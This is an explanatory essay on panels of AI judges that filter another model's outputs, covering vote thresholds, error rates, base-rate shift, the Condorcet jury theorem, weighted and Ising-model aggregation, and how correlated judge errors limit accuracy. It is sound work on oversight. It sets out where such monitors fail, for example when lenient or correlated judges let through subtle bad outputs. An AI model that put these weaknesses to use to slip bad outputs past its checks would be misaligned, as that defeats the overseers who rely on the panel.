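# Fixed and adaptive majority voting among AI judges when the share of bad outputs changes

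## How a panel of judges filters outputs, and which rates describe it

A panel of AI judges is a group of language models, or several separate calls to one model, that checks another model's outputs before anyone uses them. The model being checked, called the generator, may write code, answer customers or carry out tasks as a software agent. Each judge votes on each output, and a rule combines the votes to decide whether the system releases or rejects the output. Developers use panels because generators produce more than people can read and a single judge makes many mistakes. A majority vote makes fewer mistakes as the panel grows, provided that the judges are better than chance and err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes this condition from an eighteenth-century theorem about juries.

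Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, built panels of this kind to judge SQL database queries. Each panel had between one and six open models, which received a user's request, the layout of the database and a candidate query. The panel accepted the query only if every member voted that it was correct. To determine which queries were correct, the researchers ran each one on ten test databases and compared its results with those of a human-written reference query. They required a unanimous vote because a wrong query that is accepted can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing, while a correct query that is rejected only goes to a human reviewer.

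The rule for combining the judges' votes can be fixed, or it can adapt as results come in to keep some error rate at a target. Comparing the two kinds of rule requires a few terms, including "threshold", which has two meanings.

### Two thresholds

Many judges return a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an output is to be bad. The *score cut-off* turns that number into a vote. With a cut-off of 0.5, a judge that returns 0.62 flags the output (votes that it is bad) and a judge that returns 0.41 does not. The *vote threshold*, k, is the number of flags needed for the panel to reject an output. In a panel of five, k = 3 is ordinary majority voting. Ullah and Serwadda's unanimity rule is k = 1, since a single flag blocks a release.

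Lowering either number makes the panel stricter, so it rejects more bad outputs and more good ones. The score cut-off can be adjusted finely, but the vote threshold moves only in whole votes, so a panel of five has five useful settings.

Either the vote requirement or the score cut-off can stay fixed while the other changes. In one experiment in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), ten judges vote on each candidate, and a majority of rejections eliminates it. The majority requirement stays fixed, but the system refits the score cut-off to all past data at every step so that the running rate of bad outcomes matches a target. (High scores earn acceptance in that experiment, the reverse of the scoring described here, but the logic is the same.) Calling this system "majority voting" is accurate but omits the adaptive cut-off.

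Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, varied the vote threshold instead. They had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on high-school students' faulty Python programs. A simple majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 models flagged it raised that to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to find this threshold, so even a fixed threshold usually depends partly on the data used to choose it.

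In their study, about 9.7% of the judges' answers had no usable vote, mostly because of formatting errors. With five judges, "reject at three flags" and "release at three approvals" are the same rule only when all five votes are usable. If there are two flags, two approvals and one missing vote, the first rule releases the output and the second rejects it.

### Five judges and a thousand outputs

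The example used throughout is a panel of five judges that examines every output. Each judge flags 80% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. The judges err independently, meaning that if we already know whether an output is good or bad, one judge's vote doesn't help predict another's. The share of bad outputs starts at 20%, jumps to 80% and later returns to 20%. The operator wants bad releases to make up 5% of all outputs the panel examines.

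Judges this good are plausible but not typical. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that caught 76% of safety violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of acceptable responses. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested were far more lenient, flagging fewer than 25% of invalid outputs and under 4% of valid ones. Assuming that judges err independently is more generous than assuming they are this accurate, and judges on real panels often make the same mistakes.

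Suppose one of the five judges decides alone on 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad. It flags 160 of the bad outputs and misses 40. It also flags 80 of the 800 good outputs and passes 720. The system therefore releases 760 outputs, 40 of them bad.

| Rate | Definition | One judge, 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | bad outputs as a share of all candidates, before any filtering | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
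| Catch rate | flagged or rejected share of the bad outputs | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged or rejected share of the good outputs | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| Violation rate | bad releases as a share of all outputs examined | 40 / 1,000 = 4.0% |
| Contamination | bad releases as a share of all releases | 40 / 760 = 5.3% |

The miss rate, which is one minus the catch rate, is 20% here. A panel has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, as a single judge does. For a panel, both rates describe its rejections and depend on k.

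The violation rate divides the 40 bad releases by all outputs, while contamination divides them by released outputs only. This judge therefore meets a 5% target on the violation rate but misses it on contamination. The gap widens as the filter rejects more. If a strict panel released only 20 of 1,000 outputs and 10 of those were bad, its violation rate would be 1%, yet half of what reached users would be bad. A panel that rejected everything would have a violation rate of zero. A low violation rate therefore means little without knowing how many outputs the panel released.

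In symbols, let π be the base rate, C the panel's catch rate and F its false-alarm rate. Then

violation rate = π(1 − C)

contamination = π(1 − C) / [π(1 − C) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

The second denominator is the share of outputs that the system releases. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) derives a ratio with this denominator for the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, in a system that makes one extra judge call before the panel votes. The formula matched the observed frequencies in 10,000 simulated runs. Those runs used artificial judges whose votes were independent and each wrong a quarter of the time, so the match confirms the algebra but is little evidence about real judges.

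The *target rate*, written α, is the violation rate that an adaptive rule tries to hold, 5% in the example. Targeting the violation rate instead of contamination has consequences for users, and the strict panel above shows how much the two rates can differ.

Papers in this area use "false-positive rate" for opposite errors, so the rates they report cannot always be compared directly. Ullah and Serwadda treat "correct" as the positive class, so their false-positive rate is a miss rate, the share of wrong queries that a panel accepts. Collot and colleagues treat a violation as the positive class, so theirs is a false-alarm rate, the share of outputs without a violation that are flagged.

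Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for the separate rates. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 samples, 83 of which were violations. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second was more accurate, at 90% against 85%, because good outputs were so common that its fewer false alarms outweighed its additional missed violations. An operator who mainly wants to avoid releasing bad outputs would prefer the first.

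### A filter that demanded unanimity

Such panels also select training data. In *VAULT*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wanted new training examples for a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model wrote the examples, each with an intended label, and the researchers kept those that the classifier got wrong. Because some of these would be mislabelled rather than hard, up to three judges labelled each example, and the filter kept it only if all of them agreed with the intended label (k = 1 again).

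One judge let through 16,147 examples, two let through 9,312 and three let through 6,438. The researchers report accuracies of 91.02%, 91.49% and 92.13% for the three settings. These appear to be the retrained classifier's accuracies on a standard test set, not the judges', since the classifier also scores 92.13% in the main results.

If so, the benefit is modest. Training on unfiltered examples gave 91.55% accuracy, which was better than filtering with one or two judges but not with three. A follow-up, *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), repeated the exercise with much smaller judges. These kept more examples (17,982 with one judge, 11,436 with two and 7,905 with three) and gave lower accuracy at every panel size, from 89.74% with one judge to 90.96% with three. The judges' quality evidently mattered as well as their number. Neither paper reports how many of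 the discarded examples had correct labels, so the filter's catch rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. Going from one judge to three removed 60% of the examples, an unknown share of which were false alarms.

### When the base rate moves

A *base-rate shift* is a change in the share of bad outputs while the judges treat good and bad outputs as before. For any given setting of the thresholds, C and F stay the same and only π changes. Statisticians call this label shift, meaning that the distribution of labels changes while the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for it.

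*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) illustrates prevalence shift with a hypothetical bank. A model routes customers' messages and passes a message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. When the bank chose that cut-off, one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are, though complaints and other messages each read as they did before.

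Ordinary events can move the base rate of a judged stream just as easily. The developer may switch generators. Jain and colleagues had people check feedback from six generators, and the invalid share ranged from 4.6% to 13.5%, so switching from one to another could almost triple the base rate or cut it by two thirds. New users may ask for different things, or existing users may move on to harder tasks. The usual way of setting up a panel can also make the base rate differ between setup and the first day of use. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that developers collect human-labelled data once, in advance, often to study how a judge goes wrong, whereas live data arrive in batches that may each have a different share of correct answers.

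The base rate probably doesn't often shift alone, at least when the generator changes. Jain and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates stay stable from one generator to the next, which they call a strong assumption. Ullah and Serwadda's results give some reason to doubt it. They score judges by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. One of their two best single judges scored just under 0.4 on queries from all six generators together but above 0.8 on those from one of them. Switching to that generator would have changed the judge's rates along with the base rate. A pure base-rate shift is best understood as a simplification that isolates one cause of trouble, and real changes may add others.

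### Two senses of calibration

People call a panel "well calibrated" in two senses. In the first, the rule as a whole produces a violation rate equal to the target. If the operator sets a target of 5%, about 50 of every 1,000 outputs should be bad releases over a long run. A rate well below the target also counts as poor calibration in this sense, because it usually means the panel is rejecting good outputs unnecessarily.

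A panel is calibrated in the second sense if the number of flags gives the right probability that an output is bad. With the single judge above, 160 of the 240 flagged outputs were bad, so one flag should mean a probability of 67%. No flag should mean a probability of 5.3%, which is the same quantity as the contamination.

By Bayes' rule, as Lee and colleagues note, the probability of a true label given a verdict depends on the judge's error rates and on the base rate, meaning how common each label was to begin with. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in a thousand breaks a policy and the judge wrongly flags only one acceptable item in a thousand. Even with so low a rate of wrong flags on acceptable items, about half of the judge's flags are false.

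Iqbal and colleagues cover both senses in their question about the bank. They ask whether the model's confidence still means what it did at validation, and whether the cut-off still sends the intended share of messages to a human.

A panel can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. At a base rate of 20%, a system that ignored its judges and rejected three outputs in four at random would release 50 bad outputs for every 1,000 it received. That would meet the 5% target exactly, but its rejections would carry no information and a fifth of the outputs it released would be bad. Conversely, an operator who knows the single judge's error rates and the base rate can attach the correct probability to every verdict, but the judge's violation rate is 4.0% rather than the 5% target.

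## How accurate a vote is when judges err independently

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied how often a majority reaches the right verdict. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the panel and approaches 1. (The theorem uses odd panel sizes, so there are no ties.)

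For n voters the probability is a sum of binomial terms:

P(majority right) = Σ (n choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here (n choose j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of n. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time, a panel of five 94.2% and a panel of seven 96.7%.

The gains shrink, but they never turn negative, and Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Suppose two voters join an odd panel. They can change the verdict only if the existing vote is as close as it can be. If the panel is wrong by one vote, both newcomers must be right to rescue it, and if it is right by one vote, both must be wrong to spoil it. For a panel of n = 2m + 1, the difference between the two probabilities is

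(n choose m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ (2p − 1)

which is positive exactly when p is above one half. Below one half, each extra pair of voters makes the majority worse.

A judge's accuracy depends on two skills, flagging bad outputs and passing good ones. When 20% of outputs are bad, a judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time, yet a thousand copies of it would never catch a bad output. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a conditional version of the theorem that addresses this by requiring voters to be better than chance, and independent, given each possible state of the facts. Each judge must therefore flag more than half of the bad outputs and fewer than half of the good ones. *Jury Theorems* rejects the conclusion that huge panels become infallible, partly because real voters share evidence and circumstances that can mislead them all at once.

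### The five judges at every vote threshold

The same binomial terms cover any vote threshold. Write c for one judge's catch rate and f for one judge's false-alarm rate. A panel of n judges that rejects at k flags has

C = Σ (n choose j) cʲ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

F = Σ (n choose j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

In the running example, n = 5, c = 0.8 and f = 0.1. A bad output gets exactly three flags with probability 20.48%, four with probability 40.96% and five with probability 32.77%. A majority vote therefore catches 94.2% of bad outputs and misses 5.8%. The table gives the results for every k, with counts for 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad.

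| Reject at | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Bad outputs released (of 200) | Good outputs rejected (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 0.03% | 41% | under 1 | 328 |
| 2 flags | 0.67% | 8.1% | 1 | 65 |
| 3 flags | 5.8% | 0.86% | 12 | 7 |
| 4 flags | 26.3% | 0.05% | 53 | under 1 |
| 5 flags | 67.2% | 0.001% | 134 | under 1 |

A single judge released 40 bad outputs and rejected 80 good ones. The panel does better on both counts if it rejects an output after two or three flags. If it requires four flags, it releases more bad outputs than the single judge did, and if it requires only one, it rejects four times as many good ones.

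Li and Hai (2026) prove in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that a panel of equally skilled judges does exactly as well as one judge when its performance is averaged over all values of k. The five catch rates behind the table average 80% and the five false-alarm rates average 10%, the same as the single judge's rates. An operator who picked k at random would gain nothing, on average, from adding four judges, so the whole benefit of a panel comes from choosing k well.

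### When a simple majority is the best choice

Treating each vote as evidence shows which k is best. A judge in the example is eight times as likely to flag a bad output as a good one (0.8 against 0.1), so each flag multiplies the odds that the output is bad by 8. A good output is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one (0.9 against 0.2), so each pass divides the odds by 4.5. Three flags and two passes multiply the odds by about 25, while two flags and three passes multiply them by 0.70.

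The operator should reject an output with s flags when

[π / (1 − π)] × [cost of a bad release / cost of a wrong rejection] × (c/f)ˢ × [(1 − c)/(1 − f)]ⁿ⁻ˢ > 1

If good and bad outputs are equally common and the two mistakes are equally serious, the first two factors equal 1. If the judges are also symmetric, meaning that they are right with the same probability p on good and bad outputs, each flag cancels one pass. The decision then depends only on whether there are more flags or passes, which is simple majority voting. Shteingart and colleagues prove that no other rule makes fewer errors under those conditions.

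Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that the conditions can be slightly weaker. The priors and the harms from the two kinds of error may both be unequal, as long as they offset each other exactly. If bad outputs are a quarter as common as good ones but misjudging one does four times as much harm, a majority of equally skilled, symmetric judges is still the best rule.

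These conditions guarantee that a majority is best, but it may still be best without them, because the threshold moves only in whole votes and small asymmetries are often not enough to move it by one. The running example breaks two of the conditions: 20% of outputs are bad, and the judges miss 20% of bad outputs but wrongly flag 10% of good ones. With equal costs, a majority still makes the fewest mistakes, about 18 per 1,000 outputs, compared with 67 when the threshold is two flags and 53 when it is four.

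The majority rule may not be best when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The best k also depends on the base rate. At the example's base rate, rejecting at two flags is better than the majority rule if a bad release does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A bad release can easily be that harmful when the panel guards something important. If it does ten times as much harm, the majority rule's errors are as harmful as 123 wrong rejections per 1,000 outputs, compared with 79 for the two-flag rule. Rejecting at four flags is best only if a bad release does less than about a sixth as much harm as a wrong rejection.

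Li and Hai tested how much this choice matters using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking worked solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. They estimated each judge's error rates on half of the items, used the independence formula to pick a threshold, and measured the loss on the other half. The loss was a weighted sum of the two error rates, and the weight on wrongly accepted items ranged from a quarter to four times the weight on wrongly rejected ones. The average loss was 60.25 for simple majority and 52.50 for the chosen threshold, about 13% lower. The formula was useful even though the models' errors were not independent. (Their k counts approvals, so a strict rule has a high k in their paper but a low k in this text.)

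### Weights for judges of unequal skill

When some judges are better than others, counting votes equally wastes information. Nitzan and Paroush give the best rule for this case, which they had first studied in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If judge i is right with probability pᵢ, its vote gets the weight

wᵢ = ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

which is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. Let xᵢ be +1 for a flag and −1 for a pass. The panel rejects when

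Σ wᵢxᵢ + ln[π / (1 − π)] + ln[cost of a bad release / cost of a wrong rejection] > 0

Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derive the same weights for the case of even prior odds. A judge with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero, and a less accurate judge gets a negative weight because its votes are informative once reversed.

The weights can be very uneven. Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time and four are right 65% of the time, with equal priors and costs. The strong judge's weight is 2.94, and the others' are 0.62 each, or 2.48 together. The strong judge outvotes the other four, so the best rule is to ignore them. A simple majority of the five would be right only 85.8% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong judge alone. If the strong judge were right only 90% of the time, its weight would fall to 2.20, and the other four could overrule it, but only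 if they all agreed.

The weights depend on the judges' accuracies, which in practice must be estimated from labelled cases. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) studied how this estimation affects the rule. A judge with ten right answers out of ten, for example, has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. In simulations with five experts of random skill, the log-odds weights needed about 60 labelled cases per expert before they beat a much cruder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. Adding one to each expert's counts of right and wrong answers avoids infinite weights. This correction gave the best results of the three methods at every sample size, although the simulation drew the experts' skills from exactly the distribution that the correction assumes.

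Nitzan and Paroush also assume that each judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, but language models often are not. When the two accuracies differ, Bayes' rule gives each judge two weights, ln(c/f) towards rejection for a flag and ln[(1 − f)/(1 − c)] towards release for a pass. For the judges in the running example, these are 2.08 and 1.50, which are close enough that little changes. The two weights can differ greatly for very lenient judges.

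### Lenient judges and the four-vote veto

Jain and colleagues tested 14 judges on feedback for 366 student programs, about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges were very lenient, with catch rates below 25% and false-alarm rates below 4%. (The paper reports these as true negative rates below 25% and true positive rates above 96%.) Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid items, the most of any model, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones.

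*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports a similar leniency in panels that check code. On items where no single vote could have changed the result, the panels accepted 39.1% of incorrect code and rejected 7.5% of correct code. Both error rates were higher on items where one vote could have changed the result, but the increase was much larger for rejections of correct code. On those items, the panels accepted 53.6% of incorrect code and rejected 33.7% of correct code.

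Judges that catch only 25% of bad outputs do not meet the condition in the conditional version of Condorcet's theorem, and majority voting makes them worse at catching bad outputs. If five such judges erred independently, a majority of them would catch only 10%. Their flags are still informative. With a 4% false-alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds that an output is bad by 6.25. A pass divides those odds by only 1.28, because these judges pass nearly everything, so one flag outweighs seven passes. With 14 independent judges of this kind, a base rate of 7.5% and both kinds of error counted equally, by the formula an output should be rejected once three judges flag it.

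Jain and colleagues tried different thresholds and arrived at nearly the same number, four. Their "minority veto", which rejects an item at four flags, caught 30.9% of invalid items, against 19.2% for a majority vote, and wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid ones. If 75 of 1,000 items were invalid, a majority vote would release 61 of them and the veto 52. The veto would reject about 23 invalid items and 42 valid ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. Which filter is better depends on how much worse it is to release an invalid item than to reject a valid one.

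Fourteen independent judges with a 25% catch rate would have done better, catching 48% of bad outputs under a four-flag veto. But real judges share errors, and in this study all 14 models missed the same 26% or so of the invalid items. No vote threshold could have caught those, so even a single-flag veto would have caught at most about 74%. It would also have rejected about 42% of the valid items, since the 14 judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of them.

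### Missing votes, and what it takes to choose the threshold

The veto had a more practical advantage when votes were missing. Jain and colleagues' majority rule required eight approvals, so a missing vote counted against an item, whereas the veto counted it as a pass. When over 90% of items are valid, a pass is usually the better guess.

The researchers measured the effect by using each rule to estimate what share of a generator's feedback was valid. They compared these estimates with human labels for six generators and reported the largest error:

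| Rule | Votes missing | Largest error in the estimated valid share |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 9.7% | 17.6 points |
| Majority | 9.7% | 14.8 points |
| Majority, after repair | 3.5% | 4.8 points |
| Four-vote veto, after repair | 3.5% | 2.8 points |

The researchers mapped labels such as "incorrect" onto "invalid", matched misquoted feedback to the original text and reconciled line numbers. These simple repairs cut the majority's largest error by two thirds without changing the judges. An operator whose voting rule counts approvals should probably fix the output format before adding judges.

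A rule can estimate the valid share accurately and still be a poor filter, because wrongly accepted items and wrongly rejected ones cancel out in the estimate. In the example of 1,000 items, the veto accepts 52 invalid items and rejects 42 valid ones, so it accepts 935 items when 925 are valid. Its estimate is off by only one percentage point, even though more than 90 of its verdicts are wrong.

Choosing the threshold of four required human labels, and labelling the feedback of five of the six generators took Jain and colleagues an estimated 200 person-hours. The 2.8-point error is probably somewhat too low, because they chose the threshold that gave the lowest error on the same six generators. The veto's largest error was 4.4 points in a test on held-out generators that used the unrepaired votes.

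Measuring lenient judges takes especially many labels, because a judge's catch rate can only be measured on bad outputs. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, someone has to label about 800 to find 60 bad ones. Jain and colleagues used their labels more efficiently, with a regression that estimates each judge's catch and false-alarm rates together with each generator's share of valid outputs. With five labelled generators, its largest error on the remaining one was 1.2 points. The regression corrects the estimate of how many outputs are bad, but it doesn't identify which ones to reject.

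## What shared errors take away from a panel

The figures so far for the five judges rest on conditional independence, the assumption that judges err independently among the good outputs and among the bad ones. Under this assumption, a judge that misses 20% of all bad outputs also misses 20% of the bad outputs that another judge missed. Real judges miss a larger share of these because some bad outputs are hard for all of them to catch.

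Suppose that three quarters of the bad outputs are obvious and each judge catches 95% of them, while the rest are subtle and each judge catches only 35%. Suppose also that the judges err independently within each group. Each judge then catches 80% of bad outputs overall. A majority of five misses 19.2%, compared with 5.8% under full independence and 20% for one judge alone. The panel catches almost every obvious case but misses about three quarters of the subtle ones. A very large panel would do worse, because it would miss all the subtle ones, which are 25% of the total.

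The judges in this example never see each other's votes, but their errors can still be correlated for many reasons, including overlapping training data and persuasive wording in the output. The example illustrates a dilemma described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If we sort outputs finely enough for judges to err independently within each group, they will be wrong more often than right in some groups, and a majority vote in those groups will be wrong even more often than a single judge.

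### Effective votes

A panel's effective number of votes is the size of an independent panel whose average error would vary just as much. If n judges have errors with variance σ² and average pairwise correlation r, the variance of their average error is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. For m independent judges it is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli applied this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to nine judges from seven model families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation would barely help, because the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/r, about 2.6 here. Panels of five drawn from the nine averaged 1.96 effective votes.

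The judges worked on language inference. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, they sorted pairs of sentences into the three classes used in *VAULT* (follows, contradicts or neither). In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated each judge's error rates separately for easy, medium and hard items, then simulated votes with those rates but no other connection between judges. The shortfall is how much worse the real panel did than the simulated one.

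| Dataset | Effective votes | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 points |

The panel was no better than its best member on MNLI and clearly worse on the other two datasets. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires labels. But six of the nine judges each made the panel less accurate on MNLI, since removing any one of them raised its accuracy.

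Shared errors also made unanimous verdicts less reliable. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on about 99.98%.

Ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main reason the panel has so few effective votes, although people disagree about many of these items and the "correct" label may therefore be arbitrary. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, a dataset of paired responses in which one is known to be better. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94.

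### How far to trust the effective-vote count

The formula pools errors on good and bad outputs, which can mislead when judges are lenient. Suppose the lenient judges from the previous section, which catch 25% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 4% of good ones, err independently given the type of output. At a base rate of 7.5%, their errors still have a correlation of 0.41, only because they all tend to be wrong on bad outputs. At a base rate of 20%, the same judges' errors would have a correlation of 0.54. An effective-vote count measured at one base rate may therefore not hold at another. Kohli's result holds despite this problem, because the count stayed between 1.85 and 2.40 on MNLI when computed separately for each correct label.

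A panel with more effective votes is not always more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured several panels on the same 400 RewardBench comparisons. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56, which left 1.41 effective votes out of three. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones had 3.83 out of eleven. The three frontier models were still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%, because each of them was much better than the small models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations for e-commerce data had about 2.6 effective votes but beat each of its members.

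The evidence on choosing judges from different companies is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped. In Kohli's panel the difference was under 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Operators therefore need to measure the correlation on labelled outputs, because a panel drawn from different companies isn't necessarily diverse.

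### The shared-factor model and its error floor

Li and Hai model shared errors in a way that also shows what happens as a panel grows. The model comes from credit risk. For each output, judge i has a hidden score

Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

where W and the εᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. W is the same for every judge and represents whatever makes this output misleading to all of them, while εᵢ belongs to judge i alone. The judge is right when Zᵢ is below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This makes every judge right with probability p. The parameter ρ is the *latent correlation*, and it can differ between good and bad outputs.

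In an infinitely large panel, the judges' individual quirks average out and only W matters. A majority is then wrong whenever √ρ W exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

When judges are 80% accurate and have a latent correlation of 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8)/√0.6 = 0.842/0.775 = 1.087, which gives an error floor of 13.9%. Even an infinite panel therefore removes less than a third of a single judge's 20% error rate.

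Five judges already get most of that benefit. If the judges in the running example had a latent correlation of 0.6 on both good and bad outputs, their majority vote would miss 16.0% of bad outputs instead of 5.8% and wrongly reject 6.5% of good ones instead of 0.86%.

Shared errors also make the panel's calibration worse. When 20% of outputs are bad and all five judges flag an output, the probability that it is bad would be 99.99% if the judges were independent, but with shared errors it is about 93%. An operator who assumed independence and multiplied the odds by 8 for each flag would be far too confident.

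### Measured correlations

A latent correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In the votes of 28 models described earlier, Li and Hai found that pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Latent correlations are higher than the plain correlations used in the effective-votes formula. For judges that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a plain correlation of about 0.37, which is close to the 0.391 Kohli found with different judges and tasks.

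The correlation estimates vary widely around the averages, with the middle 90% running from about 0.24 to 0.85. For judges that are 80% accurate, the floor is 21% of a single judge's error at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end. Li and Hai couldn't estimate correlations for judges that approve or reject nearly everything, so these figures leave out the most lenient judges.

Repeated calls to one model make a much worse panel than calls to different models, and they add almost nothing to a single call. When Li and Hai sampled the same model several times, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote of three samples reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average.

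The floor is a theoretical limit for identical judges, but results from real panels are roughly consistent with it. When Li and Hai enlarged panels from three models to 25, the average loss fell from 0.245 to 0.194 in fact verification, from 0.527 to 0.458 in code review and from 0.522 to 0.467 in spotting misconceptions. In mathematics, where many of the models were close to guessing, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921.

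### Can a better voting rule recover the loss?

Kohli tested three alternatives to majority voting. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates without labels, by alternately guessing the correct answers from the votes and updating the error rates from those guesses. It closed 10.5% of the shortfall on AlphaNLI, a gain of 0.8 points, but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy changed almost nothing. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. Kohli concludes that established methods with stable results close at most 11% of the shortfall, and that the main limit is the votes themselves.

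Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, obtained much larger gains. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each judge a term for its own tendency to vote one way and each pair of judges a term for their tendency to vote together. With Jᵢ = 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, the log-odds that an output is bad become

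b₀ + Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ

where the second sum runs over pairs. The pair terms can discount two judges that always agree. They can even reverse a majority. Suppose two of three judges tend to vote alike on good outputs and differently on bad ones. If those two flag an output and the third passes it, the output may well be good, despite two flags out of three.

The researchers fitted the model without labels and compared it with a weighted vote that assumes independence. With six judges, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% at judging whether a passage answers a question, and from 72% to 79% at detecting toxic comments. In a later conference poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues report results for ten judges:

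| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same pair terms for good and bad | Ising, separate pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Kohli reports how much of the gap to a hypothetical panel of independent judges was closed, while Balasubramanian and colleagues report points gained over a real voting rule. This difference explains only part of the disagreement, because a gain of 9.2 points, the size of the one on relevance, would have closed about 42% of Kohli's gap on MNLI.

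Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting also differ from an Ising model in that both ignore dependence. Kohli didn't run an Ising model, so the 11% figure is weak evidence of what one could do. In the version in the middle column of the table, the pair terms are the same for good and bad outputs, so they cancel out of the log-odds and leave an ordinary weighted vote with better weights and a better cut-off. That version achieved nearly all the improvement, so much of the gain probably came from correcting badly estimated weights, and little from information in the pattern of agreement.

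The tasks and judges also differed, and the Ising results don't include a comparison with the best single judge, which Kohli's panels failed. That comparison matters because a rule can beat a poor weighted vote by nine points and still do worse than one good model.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores reflect both true quality and shared distractions such as length or style. Its method separates direct links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many judges, and normally treats the strongest hidden factor as quality. It needs no labels, but it would fail if that factor were a bias.

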